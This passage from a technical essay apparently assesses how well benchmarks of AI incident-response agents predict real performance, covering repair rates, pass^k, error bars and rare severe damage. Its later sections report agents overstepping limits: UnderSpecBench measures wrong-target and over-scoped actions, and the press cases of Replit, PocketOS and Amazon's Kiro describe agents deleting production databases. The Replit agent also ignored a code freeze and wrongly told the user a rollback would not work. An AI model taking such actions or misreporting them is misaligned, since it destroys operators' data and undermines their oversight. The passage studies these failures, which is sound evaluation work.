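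Runbook, which uses no language model, outscored 17 of the 18 configurations that use one. Simple rules also seem to explain Keep-agent's lead. Keep-agent and RAG share a prompt and a telemetry collection method, but Keep-agent groups alerts with rules, while RAG has the model group them. Using rules raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This is probably the study's most useful comparison for someone building an agent, and it would be hard to make on a benchmark with one fault at a time.

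As faults accumulated, the agents wrote more reports but did not act more. ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per invocation, while its reads of telemetry or system state rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. The scoring may have encouraged this, since an agent earns no credit for correlation or location unless it files a report, and it has less than two minutes to do everything.

### Could noise explain the degradation levels?

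RAG with Kimi K2.5 and OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna both repaired nothing, but the first had a degradation level of 150.5% and the second had the best level of all, 77.4%. Both results could be real, because a mistaken rollback can break a healthy service, and a restart can bring relief for a few minutes without counting as a repair.

Completed repairs can't account for much of the variation. If every fault did about the same harm, repairing 2.4% of them could lower the level by at most 2.4 points. The rest must come from temporary relief, damage the agents did, or chance.

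ORBIT's results give an idea of how much chance matters. ORBIT never took an action with either model, so its level should have been 100% both times, but it was 92.8% and 98.6%. Live systems don't behave identically twice. The runs also differ in length, because the schedule pauses while the benchmark installs or removes a fault, and bad requests have more time to build up in a longer run. (These pauses are also how COCA's median repair time could exceed twelve minutes.)

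Tian and colleagues also recorded only one no-action run per release of the benchmark. If that run went unusually badly, every agent would look better than it was. ORBIT's results show that a gap of seven points can arise without any action, but two results are too few to put an upper limit on the noise. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 took only five actions in three runs, and its level was 124.3%. Either some of those actions were very harmful or chance can move the level by much more than seven points.

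RAG's level of 150.5% is harder to dismiss, since RAG carried out 68 actions and 47% of them hit no service with an active fault. Keep-agent carried out 69 actions and missed about as often, but its level was 92.1%. Intervention risk doesn't explain the difference either (0.015 for RAG and 0.014 for Keep-agent), because an action can stay within the affected services and still make things worse.

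RAG's figure is a good reason to check whether a few of its actions did serious damage, but it is weak evidence that RAG would make outages 50% worse elsewhere. Repeating the no-action run ten times on each application would show how much its level varies from run to run. Until someone does this, small differences from 100% mean very little.

### Faults that disappear before the repair

The most serious objection to the repair results is that agents had too little time. A four-minute fault spans about two invocations. Most alert rules wait a minute before they fire, and with Kimi K2.5, the methods that correlated many faults had median detection times of 146 to 189 seconds. An agent then has about a minute to diagnose a four-minute fault, choose a remedy and wait for it to work.

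Even a correct fix can take several minutes to work. In Keep-agent's one complete success with Kimi K2.5, a bad software image reached the checkout service at minute 62, and the agent rolled it back at minute 65. The symptom had cleared by minute 70, and the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72. If the fault had lasted seven minutes instead of ten, the same rollback would probably have earned no credit.

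With a similar fault, Claude Code tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the benchmark rejected, then found the correct rollback at minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. This run might have passed under SREGym's 30-minute limit.

The repair rate in SRE-Marathon is the share of faults that an agent can fix within a few minutes under heavy load. It doesn't estimate how many the agent would fix eventually. That number matters too, because real faults rarely clear themselves after a set time, and a slow repair is still better than an outage that lasts all day.

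### A fault every minute

The load is also far above normal. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours of work, including the write-up and follow-up fixes. SRE-Marathon's rate of sixty faults an hour is 360 times that limit. An agent might watch more services than one engineer can, but few operators would expect this many unrelated faults in one application. Tian and colleagues describe the schedule as a stress test rather than a typical hour.

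The problems in Amazon's outage overlapped because they all followed from one fault and the recovery from it, whereas SRE-Marathon picks its faults separately. The outage is a good argument for watching a system long after the first repair, but it doesn't justify injecting a new fault every minute.

The low scores may also partly reflect the choice of models. Tian and colleagues kept the cost below $8 per run and acknowledge that more capable models exist. In SREGym, the same agent, Stratus, mitigated about twice as many failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. A stronger model would probably do better in SRE-Marathon as well, but these results don't show how much better.

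### Separating overlap from time pressure

Comparing results for one model, Kimi K2.5, suggests that the gap between SREGym's mitigation rates of up to 78.5% and SRE-Marathon's 2.4% should not be attributed to overlapping faults. Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct on shorter schedules of five or ten faults, in which each fault lasted until the agent repaired it or the run ended.

| Test with Kimi K2.5 | Faults active at once | Time to repair a fault | Share repaired or mitigated |
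|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, Stratus | Usually one | 30 minutes | 40.4% |
| Short run, ReAct | Up to 5 | Until the run ends | 50.0% |
| Short run, ReAct | Up to 10 | Until the run ends | 18.3% |
| Full SRE-Marathon, ReAct | About 6, at most 11 | Usually 4 to 12 minutes | 0.6% |

Faults also overlapped in the short runs, sometimes as heavily as in the full benchmark, yet ReAct repaired 18 to 50% of them. Something other than overlap must therefore account for much of the fall to 0.6%, and the time limit is the obvious candidate. The short runs also used different faults, machines and invocation intervals, so the table does not show how much each cause contributed.

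SREGym's repair times support the same conclusion. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 averaged 1,349 seconds, with no run counted as more than 1,800. If that average covers every run, its successful mitigations must have averaged at least 683 seconds, or more than eleven minutes. Many of SRE-Marathon's faults would have disappeared by then, even if they had occurred one at a time.

Overlap probably matters. Both kinds of short run allowed more than a few minutes, but the repair rate fell from 50.0% with five faults to 18.3% with ten. The drop is about three standard errors if every fault counts as an independent trial. But faults in the same run can affect one another, and there were only six runs of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

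The objection about time does not undermine the finding that agents often reach the right service but apply the wrong remedy. In the ten-fault runs, ReAct acted on the faulty service but failed to repair it for 56% of the faults, even though none of the faults disappeared on their own. The advantage of grouping alerts by rules is also fairly well supported under this kind of load, because Keep-agent and RAG faced the same faults with the same time limits, and the gap between them appeared with both models.

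The Marathon-Score obscures the effect of time pressure. ReAct's repair rate was about eighty times higher in the five-fault runs than in the full benchmark, but its score was only 38.9 in the five-fault runs, compared with 25.4 in the full benchmark. Most of the points in both cases came from correlation, which changed little. ReAct also repaired half of the faults in the five-fault runs but completed all three stages for only 16.7%, so many of its repairs did not count toward the score. The repair rate should therefore be reported alongside the score.

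A cleaner experiment would inject the same faults one at a time and overlapping, each with and without a short time limit. Repeating each of these four conditions several times with the same agent and model would show how much of the gap comes from overlap, how much comes from the time limit, and whether the two make each other worse.

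## Whether one score predicts the next incident

With the same model, ReAct repaired half of the faults in one version of SRE-Marathon and 0.6% in another, so a score depends heavily on the test. An operator, though, wants to know whether the agent will fix the next incident, which no benchmark has included. Supporters of pass@1 read the score as the chance that the agent will. Critics object that it averages over differences that matter to an operator, since an agent may fix some faults every time and others never, or do well on one application and badly on another.

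The supporters' reading is correct if the next incident resembles a random draw from the benchmark's tasks and the benchmark has enough tasks to estimate the average well, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent's results can vary even when the fault stays the same. On ITBench, both GPT-4o's repairs and its diagnoses varied this way. Jha and colleagues found that it diagnosed one scenario correctly in eight of ten runs, another in six and a third in one.

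Researchers have studied this variation more thoroughly in coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a two-point lead based on one attempt per task may be luck. The variation remained even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was set to zero. Two attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

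To measure consistency, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For the scenario that GPT-4o diagnosed correctly in eight of ten runs, pass@1 is 0.80, but pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Pass^k falls as *k* increases, while pass@k rises because it requires only one success per group.

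### Two agents with the same pass@1

Suppose agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pass^3 (same task, three successes in three runs) | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| Pass@3 (same task, at least one success in three runs) | 0.60 | 0.936 |
| Chance of fixing one incident drawn at random | 0.60 | 0.60 |
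| Chance of fixing three incidents, each drawn at random | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The last two rows support using pass@1. If incidents arrive at random and the operator knows nothing about them in advance, the two agents are equally likely to fix the next one, and equally likely to fix all of the next three. Pass^3 matters when the same fault keeps coming back, or when the operator can choose which incidents to give the agent.

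That choice makes A easier to deploy. The earlier figures were 10 minutes for a successful repair, 30 minutes lost on a failed attempt and an hour for an engineer. With these figures, an operator who sends every incident to the agent first averages 42 minutes per repair with either agent. An operator who has learned which kinds of incident A can't fix can send those straight to an engineer, which lowers the average to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes. The operator can't do this with B, because there is no kind of incident that B always fails to fix.

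B also has an advantage, because a second attempt might work. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success and a failed one does no harm, trying twice before calling an engineer lowers B's average repair time to about 35 minutes. Both assumptions are generous for a live system. A's advantage holds only if the operator can recognize the kind of incident from its alerts, before anyone has diagnosed it.

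Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make a similar case against relying on average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They score consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A scores 1 and B scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside pass@1. They ran 15 models five times per task on τ-bench and a set of general research tasks, and found that consistency was low even in models from 2026.

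They also tested whether an agent's confidence after a task separates its successes from its failures. If it did, an operator could call an engineer whenever the agent was unsure, and even B would be fairly easy to deploy. Recent models have mostly improved at this on τ-bench but not on the research tasks. Neither test involves incident response, where an agent can at least check whether the service has recovered.

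Real agents fall between A and B. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it behaved like A and 2% if it behaved like B. Stronger models also fall between the two in incident response. On Incident-Arena, for example, GPT-6 Astra has a pass@1 of 59% and a pass^3 of 41%, while an agent like B with the same pass@1 would have a pass^3 of about 21%.

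### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Ten runs of one task show how often an agent fixes that fault. They reveal very little about the next fault, in the same way that asking one voter ten times is a poor opinion poll. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For *n* tasks with *K* runs each,

variance of the score = (*V*tasks + *V*runs / *K*) / *n*

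*V*tasks is the variance in the agent's success rate from task to task, and *V*runs is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the *V*runs term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives a *V*tasks of 1/12 and a *V*runs of 1/6. The standard formula, 1.96 times the square root of the variance, then produces these margins of error:

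| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±14 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±13 points |
| 90 | 3 | 270 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±7 points |

Running 200 tasks once each gives half the margin of error of running 20 tasks ten times each. In this example, the margin for a 20-task benchmark stays at 13 points or more, however many times the tasks are repeated.

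Researchers can also estimate the interval directly from the results by resampling whole tasks. For a benchmark with 20 tasks, a program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates pass@1 from all the runs of each task it draws. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Fu and colleagues used this method to get an interval of 43 to 74% for GPT-6 Astra. Treating its 300 runs as independent would have given about 53 to 65%, which is far too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

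ITBench may understate the uncertainty in its results. Jha and colleagues report a standard error of 1.52 percentage points for GPT-4o's mitigation rate of 11.43%, close to the 1.55 points expected from 420 independent runs. They appear to have treated every run as independent, although the runs cover only 42 tasks and those tasks contain only 21 different faults.

This problem is worse for consistent agents. With 20 tasks and ten runs of each, agent B's score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The margin for agent A, which is easier to deploy, is about 21 points, because repeating a task that A always solves adds no information.

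The formulas can fail completely on small benchmarks. Devin Oncall solved all 21 faults in SREGym-Lite. The standard formula gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, and resampling 21 successes always gives 100%. Yet an agent that solves only 87% of similar faults would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points, which includes every incident-response benchmark discussed so far, so the interval for a 20-task benchmark is only a rough guide.

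### Noise and unfamiliar failures

Even a precise interval applies only to incidents like those in the benchmark. Clark and colleagues tested two changes to the conditions in SREGym, one of which added brief, unrelated disturbances that they call noise.

| Agent and model | End-to-end, no noise | End-to-end, with noise | Mitigation, no noise | Mitigation, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
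| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

With noise added, end-to-end success fell for all four agents, but mitigation hardly changed except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17 points and dropped from first place to third. An operator of a noisy system who chose an agent by its mitigation rate without noise would have picked the one whose rate fell most. Because noise lowers the agents' scores by different amounts, an operator can't adjust for it by subtracting the same few points from every published score.

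The other comparison is between kinds of failure. SREGym has 34 tasks from older benchmarks, 43 that use similar faults in different applications or components, and 13 with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults. The table shows end-to-end success without noise.

| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34 tasks) | Similar faults, different systems (43 tasks) | New kinds of failure (13 tasks) |
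|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The middle column supports using pass@1 to predict the next incident. When a familiar kind of fault appeared somewhere else, three of the four combinations did slightly better and the fourth did slightly worse. The last column offers much less support, because success fell by more than half for every combination.

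With only thirteen tasks, chance can change the scores a lot. Claude Code's end-to-end success on the new kinds of failure rose from 28.2% to 48.7% with noise, or from 11 to 19 of 39 runs. Noise is unlikely to help an agent, so most of that rise is probably luck. The drop for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, from 63.7% to 17.9%, is harder to attribute to luck. It exceeds three standard errors even in the worst case for precision, where all three runs of a task always have the same result. There is little doubt that success fell, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

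Some of these failures occurred in every run examined. In one task, reads from a machine's disk fail intermittently. Clark and colleagues examined three runs each of Stratus and Claude Code on this task. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, and a pass requires 0.78. The agents blamed the application's error handling every time and never suggested examining the disk. An operator could in principle keep such faults away from the agent, as with agent A, but the symptoms looked like an application problem, so the operator might not recognize this as one of those faults.

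If an operator can estimate how common each kind of incident is, separate scores are more useful than the overall one. The expected success rate is

Σ (share of incidents of each kind × success rate on that kind)

A benchmark's pass@1 is an average of an agent's success rates on different kinds of tasks, weighted by shares that the benchmark's designers chose. Those shares may not match the mix of incidents at any company. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 scores 54.8% overall on SREGym, where new kinds of failure make up 14% of the tasks. It succeeds on 17.9% of those tasks and about 61% of the others. At a company where half of the incidents were of the new kinds, the same agent's expected success rate would be about 39% (0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 17.9).

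### Leads that reverse on another system

Even if a score is wrong for a particular company, the ranking might still hold there. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) tested this in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* for programs that diagnose incidents from recorded telemetry. They ran 16 methods on three benchmark collections covering 11 applications or traffic scenarios. Most of the methods are statistical, and none repairs anything.

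Two of their comparisons show how an average can mislead. The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, on three demonstration applications:

| Comparison | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO minus CausalRCA | +12.0 | +67.2 | +42.4 | +40.5 | 28 |
| RCD minus CausalRCA | −7.5 | +21.3 | −4.8 | +3.0 | 16 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the three differences. BARO's average lead is larger than its spread, and BARO is ahead on every application. RCD also leads CausalRCA on average, but only because of Sock Shop. It is behind on the other two applications.

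Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 23 comparisons between published methods. Of the 15 leads larger than their spread, 14 held on every system. Of the 8 leads smaller than their spread, 6 reversed on at least one system. Leaderboards usually publish the lead without the spread, so readers can't tell whether a lead is larger than its spread.

One analysis imitated an operator choosing a method for a new system. It left out one system at a time, ranked the methods on the rest, and compared each pair of neighbors in the ranking on the system left out. The higher-ranked method did better in 26 of 36 comparisons, tied in 2, and did worse in 8, which is much better than a coin toss. But 11 of the comparisons were easy because they involved a method that never beat any other. In the remaining 25, the ranking was wrong about a third of the time.

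Comparing the lead with the spread did not help in this test. When Hu and colleagues calculated both without the left-out system, 4 of the 19 leads that exceeded their spread were wrong, as were 4 of the other 17. The comparison describes well how steady a lead has been on known systems, but it predicts results on an unknown one poorly.

A result may not even carry over to the same application. A second release of one benchmark has new incidents from the same three applications and more kinds of measurement, including disk activity. BARO's accuracy on Sock Shop fell from 84.8% to 6.7% because it ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 incidents, whatever the fault was. The correct cause was still among its top three candidates in 96% of cases. A company could see a similar drop just from upgrading its monitoring.

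Language-model agents may handle an extra measurement better, since they can reason about what it means, but their rankings still seem to reverse. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by five points on Incident-Arena overall but trails it by two on the chat application. On one task in the business software, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none.

Releasing the result of every run would let operators look for such reversals themselves. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on diagnosis methods, and none provided enough data to recheck all of its main comparisons without rerunning the methods.

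### Testing a score against later incidents

An operator could test most directly whether a score predicts later performance by scoring several agents on its own past incidents, deploying them, and comparing the scores with how the agents perform on new incidents. No published study appears to have done this.

Companies have part of what they would need. The monitoring company Datadog tests its agent, Bits AI SRE, by replaying recorded telemetry, with labels collected from hundreds of its own teams. It had also tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems kept changing and the original data expired. Replays can test an agent's diagnosis but not its repair, because recorded telemetry doesn't change when the agent makes a repair. To test a repair, the company would have to recreate the fault in a working copy of its system.

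Testing on past incidents can also make an agent look better than it is. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that incident archives are full of near-duplicates, such as recurring alerts. If a developer tunes an agent on one outage and tests it on a near-copy, the agent may only need to repeat the old fix. Developers can avoid this by splitting the archive by date, removing duplicates across the split, and testing only on the later part.

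The archive may also leave out some kinds of incident, such as problems that an engineer fixed without opening a ticket. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with replaying old work queues, which omit requests that people diverted by hand or never submitted. The book recommends holding back a later period for a final test and then deploying in stages.

*CARE* (2026) describes a procedure of this type for customer-service agents. A new version must first pass tests on simulated conversations. It then handles part of the live traffic while the old version handles the rest, so a change in the customers' requests affects both versions equally.

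An operator could adapt this to incident response by recording each agent's predicted success rate before the trial, assigning incoming incidents to the agents at random, and having engineers judge the repairs without knowing which agent made them. With a predicted rate of 60%, a hundred incidents would give a margin of error of about 10 points and an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 46% or lower. Testing the success rate takes far fewer incidents than the thousands needed to detect a modest change in MTTR, because one very long outage counts as only one failure.

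The trial should include two predictions for every agent, one from a public benchmark such as SREGym and one from the operator's own past incidents. If the benchmark predicted later results about as well as the past incidents did, there would be a strong case for using pass@1 to choose an agent. If only the past incidents predicted later results, operators would have to run their own tests, and public scores would mainly help them decide which agents to try.

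## Whether the scores can register rare, severe damage

A trial of a hundred incidents can show whether an agent's success rate is close to the claimed rate, but it would probably miss damage that happens once in 500 incidents. Even if the damage occurred, pass@1 would hardly change. A run in which the agent deletes a customer database and a run in which it times out both count as one failure. If the check doesn't cover the missing data, the deletion may even count as a success. Mean time to repair has the same weakness. With a 30-minute timeout cap, a run that times out adds 1,800 seconds to the total, whatever the agent did to the system.

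### Which side effects an operator can undo

Some side effects disappear within minutes and others are permanent.

| Side effect | Example | What an operator can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra restart | The agent restarts healthy services while looking for the faulty one | The service, usually within minutes | Requests that failed in the meantime and anything held only in memory |
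| Widened permission | The agent gives every program access to a database because one program lacked it | The old setting | The privacy of anything an intruder read in the meantime |
| Disabled safeguard | The agent switches off an alert or a traffic limit | The safeguard | Whatever it would have protected in the meantime |
| Destroyed evidence | The agent deletes a crashed pod along with its logs | Only what another system had copied | Clues to the fault |
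| Lost data | The agent deletes a database | Data up to the last surviving backup | Everything newer, or everything if the backups are gone too |

An operator can reverse a widened permission with one command, but only after noticing it. Unlike a failed restart, a widened permission sets off no alert and may stay in place for months. A side effect that is easy to undo can therefore do more harm than an obvious one that is hard to undo.

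Quick mitigations often destroy evidence. Restarting a program may restore service at once but erase the memory contents that would have explained the crash. An agent can avoid some of this loss by copying the logs first, but that slightly lengthens the repair and does not improve its score on a benchmark that checks only whether the service is back.

### How often agents overstep

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user intended. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine tasks in software development and operations, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The agents run each command without asking for confirmation.

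Each task comes in 32 wordings, all with the same system and correct action. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how exactly they name the object, and whether they place the action in a contained area or in shared production systems. A vague wording might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit.

A program compares the system before and after each run to check for two kinds of violation, which can occur together. *Wrong Target* means the agent changed an object other than the intended one. *OverScope* means it did more than the task required, for instance by using a broader or more destructive command on the right object.

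| Agent and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes | Runs with a violation | Violations as a share of runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

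The violation rates in the last column, 55.8 to 67.8%, are shares of the runs in which the agent acted, though the abstract and Incident-Arena's developers present them as shares of all runs. In many of the other runs, the agent asked a question or stopped, so the violation rate over all runs is 27.0 to 46.3%.

Vague targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named one specific object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, only 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of them. Signs of danger had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained area and in 64.0% when it described shared production systems.

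An alert is also a vague instruction, since it reports a symptom but not what to change. But an incident-response agent can often work that out from the telemetry, whereas in UnderSpecBench the missing detail may be something only the user knows. The benchmark's overall rates therefore don't carry over to incident response.

Agents overstepped the scope most often on the tasks closest to on-call work. They did so in 59.8% of all runs on deployment and traffic tasks and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 37.6% on any other kind of task. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls, because changing a traffic rule or a quota can affect far more than the service the user had in mind. They treat the 77.2% only as a sign of a trend because it comes from few tasks. The models were also small, and stronger models may be more careful.

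These rates count deleting one extra temporary file as a violation, the same as deleting a production database, so they don't measure how often agents cause severe damage. The study is good evidence that agents often guess when they should ask, but how much damage a wrong guess does depends on what the agent has access to.

### Wrong actions after a correct diagnosis

Wrong actions can have causes other than a vague instruction. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that correctly diagnose a failure also choose the right recovery action. Its benchmark, R2Act, contains recordings of 302 incidents in the Online Boutique application. A model reads the recorded telemetry, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes a recovery plan. The plan consists of an operation, a target and any necessary details, such as a new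 memory limit.

The five strongest models, which could draw on retrieved reference material, named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents. But when they had both the service and the fault type right, 39.5 to 62.0% of their plans were invalid, meaning they didn't match any entry on the incident's list of accepted plans.

Of the invalid plans, 67.9% used the wrong operation, such as restarting a service when the fault was in a traffic rule. Another 29.7% used a plausible operation but were incomplete or badly formed. Only 1.3% used the right operation on the wrong target. Most of these mistakes would probably waste time rather than destroy anything, because R2Act can choose only routine operations such as restarting, scaling and rolling back.

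The rate also depends heavily on one family of faults. Ninety-six of the incidents involve DNS, the system that services use to find one another by name, and none of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them. DNS faults account for 80% of the 120 invalid plans from GLM, the best model. On the other 206 incidents, 88% of GLM's plans were valid. In a live test of another model, Qwen, the DNS plans often failed because they didn't specify which dependency to repair.

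In that live test, Qi and colleagues reproduced all 302 faults and carried out Qwen's plans. All 146 valid plans restored the service. They counted a recovery only if the plan was also on the accepted list, so the result doesn't show how many of the 156 invalid plans worked anyway or what side effects they had. Recording the state of the system after those 156 attempts would make it possible to measure the damage from wrong choices as well as their number.

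### Damage in production

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted the production database of an application Jason Lemkin was building with it. SFist (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze and that the agent ignored an instruction to show every proposed change first. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

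A more damaging case followed in 2026 at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses rely on for software. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

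The case closest to incident response happened at Amazon in December 2025. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro had reportedly run into a problem while working on its own and chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". If so, the agent was trying to fix something, although nobody has reported that it was responding to an alert.

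Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. It also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the newspaper's report of a second such outage "entirely false".

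The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because an agent can choose a destructive action and badly set permissions can let the agent carry it out.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone removed the phrase before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In its own post, Amazon calls the cause unrelated to AI and says its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The published accounts don't establish whether the engineer was responding to an incident.

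None of these four cases is a documented failure of an on-call agent. The Replit and PocketOS agents were doing development work, but they had the kind of access that an incident-response agent may need.

Press reports also can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without it. Larger collections have the same problem. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that examined 16,586 issues concerning coding agents and found 547 confirmed safety failures, 326 of them high or critical in severity. More than 65% occurred during bug fixing or setup. People file issues mostly when something has gone wrong, so dividing 547 by 16,586 does not give the chance of a failure per task.

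### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an agent does severe damage with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is still reasonably compatible with any *p* for which this chance is at least 5%, so the 95% upper bound comes from

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is

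*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean runs | Highest rate of damage still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 270 (one agent and model in SREGym) | 1 in 90 |
| 420 (one model in ITBench) | 1 in 140 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |

If an agent completes *n* runs without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on its disaster rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 clean runs. If one run ends in disaster, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out the same rate takes about 2,400 runs. An agent that destroys data once in 500 runs on average has a 58% chance of getting through SREGym's 270 runs without doing so. At a company with a hundred incidents a year, the same agent would destroy data about once every five years.

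Even these bounds are optimistic, because benchmarks repeat their tasks. If the damage depends only on the fault, running the same fault three times adds no more information than running it once. SREGym's 90 tasks could then rule out only rates above about 1 in 30, and Incident-Arena's 20 tasks only rates above about 1 in 7. The required number of runs also doubles if the check detects only half of the cases of damage.

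A benchmark can avoid much of this problem by creating dangerous situations on purpose. Most incidents give an agent no reason to touch irreplaceable data. If one incident in 50 does, and the agent destroys the data in a tenth of those, the overall rate is 1 in 500. But it takes only about 30 runs without an error, each in a different dangerous situation, to show that the agent errs in less than a tenth of such situations. InfraBench includes a task of this type, with a damaged database that an agent can ruin by opening it too early.

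The one-in-50 figure would have to come from a company's own incident records, and benchmark designers can include only the dangers they think of. This approach is still far more practical than waiting for a rare event in ordinary tasks.

### When the higher-scoring agent is the worse choice

In this example, agent A has a higher pass@1 than agent B and repairs faster, but its risk of destroying data, though small, is greater. As in the earlier examples, a failed attempt wastes 30 minutes, and an engineer then needs an hour to fix the incident. The company considers a loss of data as bad as a week (10,080 minutes) without service.

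| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Repair time when successful | 8 min | 12 min |
| Average time without service | 24.4 min | 35.4 min |
| Chance of destroying data, per incident | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cost of lost data | 20.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Total expected loss per incident | 44.6 min | 36.4 min |

A's average time without service is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 90 = 24.4 minutes per incident, and lost data adds the equivalent of 10,080/500 = 20.2 minutes on average. A saves 11 minutes per incident on the usual measures, but B is the better choice once data loss is counted. A would be better if losing the data were no worse than about four days without service.

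The company might not find out for a long time that A can be destructive. With a hundred incidents a year, there is an 82% chance that A destroys nothing in its first year. During that year it would have the better success rate and MTTR, and anyone comparing the two agents would conclude that A was the right purchase.

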